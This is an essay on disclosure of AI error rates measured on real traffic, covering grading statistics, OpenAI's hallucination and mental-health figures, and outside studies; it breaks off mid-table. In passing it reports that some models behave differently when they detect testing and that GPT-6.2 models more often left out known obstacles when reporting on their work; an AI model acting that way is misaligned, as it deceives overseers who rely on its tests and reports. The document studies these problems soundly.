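# Should AI developers disclose error rates measured on real user traffic?

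## What a live-traffic error rate is and who wants it published

A live-traffic error rate is the share of an AI system's outputs in actual use that count as failures under a stated definition. A failure may be a false statement, a flattering reply to a bad plan, or help with something the developer's own rules forbid. Developers test their systems before release, but this rate measures how the systems perform afterwards. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, can calculate such rates because they hold production traffic, the conversations and tasks that real users bring to a released system.

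Developers publish few of the results. Some former regulators want them to make the figures public. Several researchers would prefer that governments collect the underlying data or that outside auditors examine it. Objections to these proposals include worries about users' privacy, trade secrets, lawsuits, and numbers that outsiders could easily misread. How much weight these worries deserve depends a good deal on how a developer calculates the error rate.

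### How a developer arrives at the number

To measure an error rate on live traffic, a developer must first define the error. For sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), it has to decide whether praise for a mediocre poem counts, and whether it still counts when the user asked for encouragement. The developer then draws a random sample of production traffic and passes it to a grader, the person or AI model that decides whether each output is a failure. The error rate is the number of failures divided by a denominator, which may be the number of claims, responses, users or turns (a turn is one user message and the system's reply to it). Because the rate is estimated from a sample, the developer should also state how far the true figure could be from the measured one.

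Each of these choices changes the result. Suppose one turn in 1,000 fails, every conversation has ten turns, and failures are independent. About 1% of conversations then contain a failure, so the developer can honestly publish either 0.1%, counting turns, or 1%, counting conversations.

The way conversations are sampled can also skew an error rate. For one set of tests in its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI used recordings from people who had chosen to share their voice conversations. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model or product, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Asking for consent respects privacy, but a rate calculated from such recordings would describe only the people who agreed, and they may use the product differently from everyone else.

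### Test scores and real rates

Developers publish many figures that could be mistaken for live-traffic error rates. Most of these come from offline tests, in which the developer runs a model on a fixed set of prompts outside actual use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes both offline and live-traffic measurements of the same failure, sycophancy.

For the offline test, OpenAI assembled messages that resembled production traffic and could draw out a bad response, then scored each model's replies, with lower scores being better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, and its successor gpt-5-main, the fast model in the GPT-5 system, scored 0.052, about 64% lower. OpenAI also took a preliminary measurement on real traffic by grading a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users. The prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75%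 for paid users.

The offline test therefore got the direction right and came close on the size. But OpenAI published only the percentage drop, not the rates before and after. A 75% drop could take a failure from 8% of responses to 2%, or from 0.08% to 0.02%, and the difference matters to someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot's praise. The offline scores can't supply the missing rates, because OpenAI tested on messages that could provoke flattery, and ordinary traffic has a different mixture. It is also unclear why paid users saw the larger improvement. Their case mix may differ (the blend of easy and hard tasks a system receives, which changes its error rate even if its skill does not change), or the gap may be noise. OpenAI published no uncertainty interval that would help a reader decide.

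Challenging-prompt tests, which are offline tests built from cases that earlier models failed, reflect daily use even less. In the voice tests for GPT-Live, OpenAI built each category around situations that its existing voice models were not yet handling well. It warned that the results were "not prevalence weighted" and did not reflect rates in real usage. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and the previous model scored 0.88, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 0.82 score does not mean that 18% of such conversations go wrong in daily life, because OpenAI deliberately made the test hard.

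### Counting rare failures

The failures people worry about most tend to be rare, which makes their rates hard to estimate precisely. Suppose a grader finds nine failures in a random sample of 100,000 turns. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 4 to about 17 failures per 100,000 turns. If the true rate were at the lower end, a sample of this size would contain nine or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, nine or fewer would be equally unlikely. If a competitor finds 14 failures in a sample of the same size, that doesn't show its product is worse, because chance alone often produces a gap of five.

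A related calculation tells a developer whether it should expect to see a failure at all. If the true rate is *p* and the sample holds *n* independent turns, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the true error rate is 3 in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 turns has a 95% chance (1 − e^−3) of containing at least one failure. A sample of that size with no failures therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 100,000. A service that handled a billion turns a week could still have up to about 30,000 failures every week.

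Both calculations treat turns as independent, which is not quite true. One long conversation that goes off course can produce several failures, and the interval should then be wider.

In a bigger sample, with 900 failures in ten million turns, the measured rate is still 9 per 100,000, but the interval shrinks to roughly 8.4 to 9.6. Few companies would pay people to read ten million turns, so developers use AI models as graders, but these graders make mistakes too.

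### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Take a failure with a true rate of 0.05%. The grader has a recall of 90%, meaning that it finds 90% of the true failures, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one acceptable turn in every 1,000. It sounds like a good grader. In 100,000 turns it produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 45 | 5 | 50 |
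| Acceptable turns | 100 | 99,850 | 99,950 |
| All turns | 145 | 99,855 | 100,000 |

The grader flags about 0.145% of turns, nearly three times the true rate, so a developer that published the raw figure would make its product look much worse than it is. The grader's precision, the share of its flags that are true failures, is only 31%, because acceptable turns outnumber failures so heavily that even a tiny false-alarm rate produces more false flags than true ones.

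If the developer knows the grader's error rates, it can undo the distortion. The flags come from true failures that the grader catches and acceptable turns that it misjudges:

flagged rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example this is (0.145% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.05%. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two people who published it in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026; an LLM is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots) gives this form of it for AI graders, assuming that recall exceeds the false-alarm rate, which means the grader does better than guessing.

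The correction is only as good as the developer's knowledge of its grader. That knowledge comes from a calibration set, a batch of outputs that people have labelled and the grader has labelled too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derived an interval that includes the uncertainty in this batch as well as in the main sample. They estimate the share of correct answers; with the roles swapped to suit a failure rate, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

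[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *t*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁ ] / (*r* − *f*)²

Here *p* is the flagged rate among *n* machine-graded turns, and *t* is the corrected failure rate. The false-alarm rate *f* is estimated from *m*₀ acceptable turns that people have checked, and the recall *r* from *m*₁ true failures. Running the AI grader over more traffic shrinks only the term containing *n*. When failures are rare, *t*² is very small, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate.

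The effect is large. Suppose people check 10,000 acceptable turns and find that the grader wrongly flagged ten. The false-alarm rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the corrected failure rate in the example from 0.11% down to zero. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within 0.02 percentage points would require checking nearly 100,000 acceptable turns. In one case that Lee and colleagues work through, about 200 labelled examples are enough for an interval under ten percentage points wide, but that is too wide to be useful for a failure that happens once in 2,000 turns.

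When a grader is weak, its recall is close to its false-alarm rate, so the formula's denominator is close to zero. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction then becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case where the formula fails completely. The study examined a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, and a program generated the conversations. In a batch of 100 conversations, the automated check that decided whether the agent had passed flagged none, but people who read the same transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. The flagged rate and the measured recall were both zero, so the formula could not produce an estimate.

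The cause was how the grading was set up. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI grader wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125. Its scoring sheet had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalization), so it filed nearly all its notes about mishandled confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check didn't use the scoring sheet anyway. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. A company that published this check's results would have reported a 0% failure rate without intending to deceive anyone. One study of an ordering agent can't show how common such breakdowns are, but it is a good reason to distrust any published rate that comes without the grader's recall and false-alarm rate.

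### Who would see the figures

A developer could publish its error rates to everyone. It could report them to a regulator, which might keep some of them confidential. It could give auditors or approved researchers access to its data so they could calculate the error rates themselves. Or it could keep deciding for itself what to release.

In a piece for Georgetown Law (2025), Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, three former US consumer-protection officials, argued for publication. They were responding to figures that OpenAI had released on users in mental distress. They objected that OpenAI had picked the categories itself, had not described its method in detail, and had warned that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones". They want companies to disclose safety data in real time, under consistent criteria, and to keep measuring long enough to show whether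 harms are declining. They also want independent audits that government agencies would conduct or could at least review.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes linking data about who uses AI systems, how people use them and what harm follows, and then tying the results to specific safeguards, with governments in the central role. Governments could ask companies to cooperate voluntarily, which is quick and flexible, but they may then hear mostly from companies willing to talk. They could compel answers by law, as Britain's statistics office can when it surveys businesses. They could also fund outside researchers and help them get data that is not public.

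Stein and colleagues list data that governments might request, including user numbers, usage by sector, hours of downtime, and counts of declined requests and closed accounts. The list does not include a general failure rate, so they should not be counted as supporters of published error rates. The nearest item is anonymised chat logs, supplied with users' consent, which researchers could use to study sycophancy or failed safeguards. But Stein and colleagues are also wary of complete secrecy. They note that conflicts of interest between commerce and public safety can follow when regulators promise companies full confidentiality, as some have in other industries.

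Two of the three, Stein and Dunlop, had already argued for outside access in *Safe beyond sale* (2024), an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute. They wrote that regulators should require AI companies to give external assessors and vetted researchers access, though the most sensitive information might go only to particular regulators. They did not want the state reading everyone's conversations, which they thought would limit political freedom.

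The problem with leaving disclosure to companies is that they choose what to publish. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024. He called for more disclosure but warned that companies will be "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively" on themselves. He did not accuse anyone of inventing numbers, but a developer can also mislead by leaving out the failures it has not managed to reduce.

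### What companies disclose now

The case for disclosure relies on the claim that only developers have the evidence. That is nearly true when people use ChatGPT or Claude directly. It is less true when another business builds an application on a model, because that business or the cloud company running the model may hold the logs instead. Anyone can also download an open model and run it without its developer seeing the traffic. A disclosure requirement that applied only to developers would therefore miss some of the traffic.

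*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which companies build products. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall must come from the index itself, because 55 of the indicators were new, others had become stricter, and only seven companies submitted reports, against 14 the year before. The scores within 2025 are easier to interpret. Companies earned on average 25% of the available points for usage data, 29% for impact and 43% for monitoring after release. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model, so outsiders who learned the number of failures would often lack the usage total needed to calculate an error rate.

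Even these low scores overstate the industry's openness about live-traffic error rates. A company could score full marks without publishing one, because none of the 100 indicators covers how often a model's outputs fail in use. The points for monitoring go to things like a reward scheme for people who find flaws or a procedure for reporting misuse.

The scores also varied widely, with IBM at 95 out of 100 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. Wan and colleagues take the spread as a sign that disclosure is largely up to each company. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which have their own reasons to demand information. Among the companies that declined to take part, one said this kind of transparency did not suit a firm focused on business customers, and another said its team was too busy.

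### The obstacles

The other main argument for disclosure is that tests before release miss failures. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several reasons. Developers test in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. A model may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. Some models can detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in tests than in real use.

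The report mainly catalogues obstacles to measuring systems after release, drawing on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It takes no position on whether companies should publish error rates, but it contains some version of most of the objections to publishing them.

Comparability is the hardest problem to solve. According to the workshops and papers, the field lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and the right measure depends on the use. Developers often lack ground truth, meaning reliably correct labels for checking a grader. If two companies each published a sycophancy rate today, the rates could differ in definition, denominator, grader and case mix, and comparing them would mean very little. Common rules could standardize the definition and the denominator, but case mix would remain a problem because a system that attracts harder questions will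 fail more often.

The privacy risk depends on what leaves the company. A figure like 9 per 100,000 identifies nobody, but users lose some privacy when people or machines read their conversations to produce it, and more if the conversations go to outsiders. As Stein and colleagues point out, developers already analyse usage to catch misuse, mostly by automated means, so publishing a rate need not require much new reading, though giving auditors chat logs would.

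The concern that developers would game a published error rate is harder to dismiss. Rao and colleagues heard participants raise Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people are under pressure to improve it. If a developer halves its grader's recall, the grader will catch half as many true failures, and the published rate will drop even though the product hasn't changed. Stein and colleagues make the same point about misuse statistics, which could reward companies for detecting less, and add that attackers can learn from details of misuse. An auditor who could re-grade a sample of the traffic could detect the lower recall, but a reader who sees only the published rate could not.

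One commercial objection to disclosure is trade secrecy, which applies most clearly to data on which industries and regions use a model, since competitors could use it to find gaps in the market. A failure rate alone reveals much less. The other objection is that publishing a failure rate can harm the company's reputation and its position in court. Wan and colleagues accept that injured customers could be more likely to sue a company that reports risks. If only one company publishes, it alone takes on these risks, while a rival that never measured its failure rate looks better. This second objection is much weaker where every competitor has the same duty to publish.

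Measuring failures properly is also expensive. Participants in the NIST workshops cited the cost of computing, the shortage of qualified staff and the cost of keeping people involved in grading. The calibration arithmetic above supports this. Any developer that does this work bears these burdens, whether or not it discloses the result. The participants also complained that much of the relevant information is proprietary, and that some of those who hold it have reasons to withhold what one participant called "socially useful, but personally disfavorable information".

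## Factual errors in ChatGPT, from GPT-5 to GPT-6

Error rates are hard to compare between companies but should be easier to compare within one. OpenAI's staff have measured factual errors in several releases of ChatGPT, and the company has published the figures. If the public can learn from voluntary disclosure whether a system is becoming more reliable, it should be able to do so from these figures.

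OpenAI calls these errors hallucinations, the field's usual word for false statements that a model presents as fact. It has measured both the share of factual claims that are wrong (the claim-level rate) and the share of responses that contain at least one error (the response-level rate). Since August 2025 OpenAI has changed which of these rates it reports, how serious an error must be to count, and which prompts it uses.

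### How OpenAI checked GPT-5's answers

For GPT-5, OpenAI gave models with web browsing enabled a set of prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access then extracted the factual claims from each answer and checked them for minor and major errors. The claim-level error rate included both kinds, while the response-level rate included only major errors. The result is not quite a live-traffic error rate, because the prompts were only representative of real traffic, but it is much closer to one than a score on quiz questions.

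The fast model, gpt-5-main, had a claim-level error rate 26% lower than GPT-4o's, and 44% fewer of its responses contained a major error. For gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before answering, the reductions were 65% and 78% compared with its predecessor, o3. The response-level rate fell more in both cases, either because major errors fell faster than minor ones or because the new models made fewer claims per answer, but it isn't possible to tell which from the percentages alone.

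To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge the extracted claims independently, and these people agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to catch real errors the people had missed, which gave OpenAI confidence in the grader.

That explanation is plausible, since a model with a search engine can look up a date that a tired rater might accept without checking. But OpenAI did not report how many disagreements it inspected, how often the grader was right, or whether the inspectors knew which verdict was the grader's. Inspecting disagreements also cannot uncover errors that both the grader and the raters missed, or false claims that the grader never extracted.

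The 75% agreement could also be little better than chance. Most claims are true, so two judges could often agree by guessing. If each marked a random 15% of claims as wrong, they would agree on 74.5% of them (0.85² + 0.15²). If OpenAI instead chose a batch in which the grader had marked half the claims as wrong, guessing would produce only 50% agreement, and 75% would be decent evidence of skill. OpenAI did not explain how it chose the claims, so we can't tell which case applies.

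A weak grader distorts a comparison between two models less than an estimate of one model's error rate, provided it makes the same mistakes on both models. A constant false-alarm rate would make an improvement look smaller than it was. The comparison becomes unreliable if one model's claims are harder to check.

The choice of prompts also has a large effect. OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking and o3 on public question sets, including LongFact, which asks for detailed accounts of people, places and concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. On these two sets, gpt-5-thinking made over 80% fewer factual errors than o3. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without the web, the share of wrong answers fell from 46% to 40%, a relative reduction of 13%. The measured reduction in errors between the same two models is therefore 13%, 65% or more than 80%, depending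 on the questions.

SimpleQA also shows that a model can make fewer errors without giving more correct answers. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of the questions incorrectly, against 75% for its predecessor, o4-mini. But it answered only 22% correctly, slightly less than o4-mini's 24%. Its error rate fell mostly because it declined to answer about half the questions. Declining is often the right thing to do, but if a company published only the error rate, readers would think the model had answered many more questions correctly.

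### GPT-5.2: one wrong claim in 125, or one bad response in 17

OpenAI used the same kind of test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company summed up GPT-5.2 Thinking as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. Aigazine, an AI news site, reported the rates behind that summary:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
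|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

In the same set of answers from GPT-5.2 Thinking, about 0.8% of claims were wrong and about 5.8% of responses contained a major error. A company that wanted to look good would advertise the lower rate, but the higher one matters more to someone relying on a whole answer.

The table also shows that GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so GPT-5.2's claim-level error rate is 47% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 27% lower than GPT-5's. Aigazine described an improvement of roughly 30% to 40%, a much stronger claim than OpenAI made. OpenAI's caution seems sensible. Aigazine reported that the test used thousands of prompts, and if that meant 2,000 per model, the gap between 7.3% and 5.8% would be close to what chance alone can produce.

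OpenAI also broke the results down by subject. With browsing, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in each of five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events and news. The breakdown is more useful than a single average across all topics because wrong answers in these areas can have serious consequences.

### Why GPT-5.5's claims improved more than its responses

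The factual-error test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) used different prompts, taken from conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI removed identifying details and warned that these conversations were especially prone to hallucination and did not represent ordinary traffic.

There are good reasons to test on conversations that users flagged. If fewer than 1% of claims are wrong, a developer has to grade a great many to find anything worth fixing. Flagged conversations have a higher share of errors, and those errors bothered someone enough to report them. But the set leaves out every falsehood that users believed, and those may do more harm than the ones they noticed.

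Choosing prompts by past failure can also exaggerate progress, because a model that answers a prompt wrongly once may answer it correctly the next time. Suppose a model errs at random in 10% of its answers and users flag every error. If the same model answered the flagged prompts again, it would get about 90% right without having improved. Running the old and new models afresh on the same prompts removes this element of luck, but the prompts may still be unusually hard for the old model. OpenAI did not specify which earlier models had produced the flagged conversations.

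On this test, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation was that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response. The arithmetic supports this. The earlier formula for finding a failure in a sample, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also gives the chance of an error in a response with *n* claims, each wrong with probability *p*. With invented numbers:

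| | Claims per response | Wrong claims | Responses with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 5% | 40.1% |
| New model | 12 | 4% | 38.7% |
| New model, if it wrote as little as the old one | 10 | 4% | 33.5% |

The new model's claim-level error rate is a fifth lower, but its response-level rate is only about 3.5% lower because its answers are longer. With 13 claims per response, the response-level rate would be 41.2%, which is higher than the old model's. Real errors tend to cluster within an answer, but longer answers still offset gains in claim-level accuracy.

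Which rate matters more depends on how the answer is used. The longer answers in the example contain about 11.5 true claims on average, up from 9.5, and a user who wants background may find the extra claims useful. A lawyer who pastes the whole answer into a filing gains very little from them. Developers can also game either rate, lowering the claim-level rate by padding answers with easy, true claims or the response-level rate by making answers shorter. If a company published both rates and the average number of claims per answer, readers could easily spot either trick.

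OpenAI's phrase "23% more likely to be factually correct" is also ambiguous. Taken literally, it means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%, for instance from 75% to 92%. In that case, at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because otherwise the new share would exceed 100%. If OpenAI meant that 23% fewer claims were wrong, GPT-5.4 could have had almost any error rate.

The GPT-5.5 card also reports a separate test for deceptive behaviour on representative ChatGPT prompts, in which the model's estimated rate of fabricated facts was higher than GPT-5.4's. OpenAI suspected that its process for removing personal details had caused false alarms, possibly affecting the two models differently, and promised to investigate. That may well be right, because altering details in a conversation can make an accurate statement look invented. But OpenAI gave no comparable explanation of how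 grading errors might have affected the favourable result.

GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI says it produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a website that collects published claims and the evidence for them. On conversations that users had flagged, the reduction in inaccurate claims was 37.3%. Both figures compare the same two models, so a headline that quotes either one without naming the prompts leaves out essential information.

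### Where the series breaks

For the next card, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI again used flagged conversations but replaced the claim-level rate with a measure of how often the model repeats the specific error the user had reported. It kept a response-level rate, the share of responses with any error. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made "slightly fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often.

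GPT-5.5 had looked best on the claim-level rate, so dropping that measure was not an obvious attempt to flatter the model. The new measure is also easy to understand, since it shows whether OpenAI has fixed the mistakes people complained about. But without a count of claims, a reader can't tell whether the remaining improvement came from better accuracy or shorter answers. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,764 characters, down from 2,313 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench scores for length because longer answers can score more points. It described no such adjustment for factual errors, though longer answers have more chances to contain one. If GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote less in the flagged conversations, errors could have dropped slightly without any gain in accuracy.

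In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, the company kept both measures and found that Astra made "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, particularly when the model had little time to reason. It added a stronger warning that error rates on this test should be much higher than those in production. The response-level results in the five cards compare as follows:

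| Release | Prompts | Response counts as a failure if it has | Change, as OpenAI described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Representative | A major error | 44% fewer than GPT-4o (main); 78% fewer than o3 (thinking) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Representative | A major error | On par with or slightly better than predecessors |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Flagged by users | A factual error | 3% fewer than GPT-5.4 |
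| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Flagged by users | Any error | Slightly fewer than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged by users | Any error | Substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol |

Readers cannot calculate from these results how much more reliable ChatGPT became between GPT-5 and GPT-6. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, both the prompts and the threshold for a failure changed. From GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI plotted the rates in charts but described the changes only in words such as "slightly" and "substantially", which cannot be combined into a total. Each model very likely improved on the one before, because OpenAI ran old and new models on the same test each time.

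OpenAI could have changed its test and kept the old and new results comparable by running GPT-5.5 on both the representative and the flagged prompts and publishing both results. Statistical offices can do this when they replace the basket of goods behind a price index. They price both baskets for one period and use the overlap to join the old series to the new.

OpenAI continued to report the flagged-conversation test in October, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. It gave factual errors less prominence when it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, went through the seven points that open the new system card, and none concerns factual errors. The closest is an admission that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting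 on their work.

A day after GPT-6.2's release, *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark), reported that developers who had tried the models complained of more hallucinations. Early complaints like these don't show how often the models make errors, because the total number of responses is unknown and unhappy testers are the most likely to post. Checking the developers' claim would require comparing the error rates of GPT-6.2 and its predecessor on the same prompts.

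### The 4.2% hallucination rate

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, also included scores on an "internal hallucination benchmark", which probably measures false claims a model makes about itself, such as having a tool it lacks, rather than false statements about the world. Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%, with lower scores being better. OpenAI listed this result under alignment, and elsewhere in the post it described a "capability-hallucination evaluation" on which Astra made fewer misleading claims about its own capabilities. It also wrote that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do, which matches the ratio between the two benchmark scores.

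The figure also changed on launch day. For a Fortune article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post. Early copies had Astra at 4.2% and Sol at 12.2%. By 5:20 that afternoon the rates were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next evening OpenAI had restored the original numbers. A spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that the company had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate. But a couple of points is a lot when the rate is 4.2%. The revision raised Sol's rate from about three times Astra's to nearly five times.

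Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that companies can rerun tests quickly under different conditions and that better scores help their marketing. They also complained that the system card contained "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without that number, readers cannot judge whether noise could explain the change. With 500 items, 4.2% would be 21 failures and 2% would be ten, and the 95% intervals (roughly 3% to 6% and 1% to 4%) would overlap. With 5,000 items, the intervals would be far apart, and noise would be a poor explanation. OpenAI's description of the card's test on flagged conversations also omits the number of conversations.

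In OpenAI's defence, it ended up with the less flattering figure, and some of its other revisions raised the scores of Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because the model's settings are still shifting in the days before a launch. He wanted companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score. An explanation would take little effort, and it would have helped readers here more than a more precise score.

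### When outsiders choose the questions

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study that OpenAI did not control. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, and judged about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

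The broadcasters' 45% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's rate of under 1% for claims about current events and news. The broadcasters counted answers, while OpenAI counted claims. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the answer has an 18% chance of containing an error. The broadcasters also counted missing or misleading sources, opinion presented as fact, and lack of context, so an answer could fail without containing a false statement. Their 45% is an average over four products, and Gemini's 76% raised it. They collected the answers in May and June 2025, before GPT-5 was released, whereas OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing.

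The broadcasters' 20% for accuracy measures something closer to OpenAI's response-level rate, but the two still can't be compared directly. OpenAI's 5.8% covers everything people ask ChatGPT, while the broadcasters asked only about news, where information quickly goes out of date. Journalists may also apply a stricter standard for major errors than OpenAI's grader does.

Independent tests also have limits. Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they have a reason to look hard for faults, and their questions were not a random sample of what people ask. But OpenAI could not choose the questions, redefine an error between releases or decide whether to publish the result. OpenAI could also run its grader on the answers the broadcasters tested, and the journalists could judge a random sample of the answers OpenAI tested. Either check would show how much of the gap between their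 results comes from the graders and how much from the questions.

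## ChatGPT's figures on suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance

Broadcasters could test ChatGPT's answers about the news by asking it questions, but only OpenAI sees enough of its conversations to estimate how many suicidal people confide in it. On 27 October 2025 the company published estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, with help from more than 170 clinicians, and reported that the new version responded much better to people in distress.

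### How many people bring such conversations

OpenAI estimated the share of weekly ChatGPT users, and the share of all messages, involved in three kinds of conversation. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, the figure used in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

| | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
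| Indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The two suicide percentages use different definitions. For users, OpenAI counted only explicit indicators of possible planning or intent, while for messages it also counted implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The percentages in the other rows are easier to combine. If people with signs of psychosis or mania sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages would show those signs. The fraction would be lower if they send more than average, which they may well do. Most of their messages therefore look ordinary, which is a good reason to grade whole conversations as well as single replies.

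The three groups can't be added together, because OpenAI warned that some users fall into more than one. The total is between 1.2 million people, if the groups overlap completely, and 2.96 million, if they don't overlap at all.

The shares also do not show that ChatGPT makes people ill. Platformer pointed out that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. A yearly survey and a weekly count of chats measure different things, but any service with 800 million users will have many in distress.

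### The missing failure rate

All these figures describe ChatGPT's users, not how often it answers them badly. A chatbot could have many suicidal users and respond well to all of them, or have few and give half of them dangerous advice. To tell these cases apart, readers would need an error rate for ChatGPT's answers in such conversations, measured on live traffic.

OpenAI published only how far the rate of responses that did "not fully comply with desired behavior" had fallen since the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. It estimated a fall of 65% for difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance.

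As with the falls in sycophancy that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, a 65% reduction could describe very different products. Suppose ChatGPT answers a million messages a week from people at risk of suicide. These starting rates are invented:

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Bad answers before | Bad answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 200,000 | 70,000 |
| 2% | 0.7% | 20,000 | 7,000 |
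| 0.02% | 0.007% | 200 | 70 |

In the top row, a parent would have good reason to keep a suicidal teenager away from ChatGPT even after the update. In the bottom row, bad answers were already rare before the update. OpenAI must have estimated the rates before and after the update to calculate the reduction. It may have trusted the reduction more than the rates, since grading errors distort comparisons less. But it could have published the rates with wide intervals and explained the uncertainty.

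OpenAI counts any answer that falls short of full compliance as a failure, whether it omits a helpline or helps someone plan their death. It did not break the failures down by severity, so readers can't tell whether the most dangerous ones also fell by 65%.

OpenAI published absolute scores from offline tests. On more than 1,000 challenging conversations about mental health, its automated grader rated the August model compliant 27% of the time and the October model 92%. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* repeated these scores and mentioned that they came from automated evaluations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) makes clear that the tests used challenging prompts, but a reader of the article could still easily and wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had been mishandling 73% of conversations with users who showed signs of psychosis.

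The offline scores are more useful for checking the size of the improvement. Converted into reductions in bad answers, they compare with OpenAI's other results as follows:

| | Production traffic, against August's GPT-5 | Automated test, against August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
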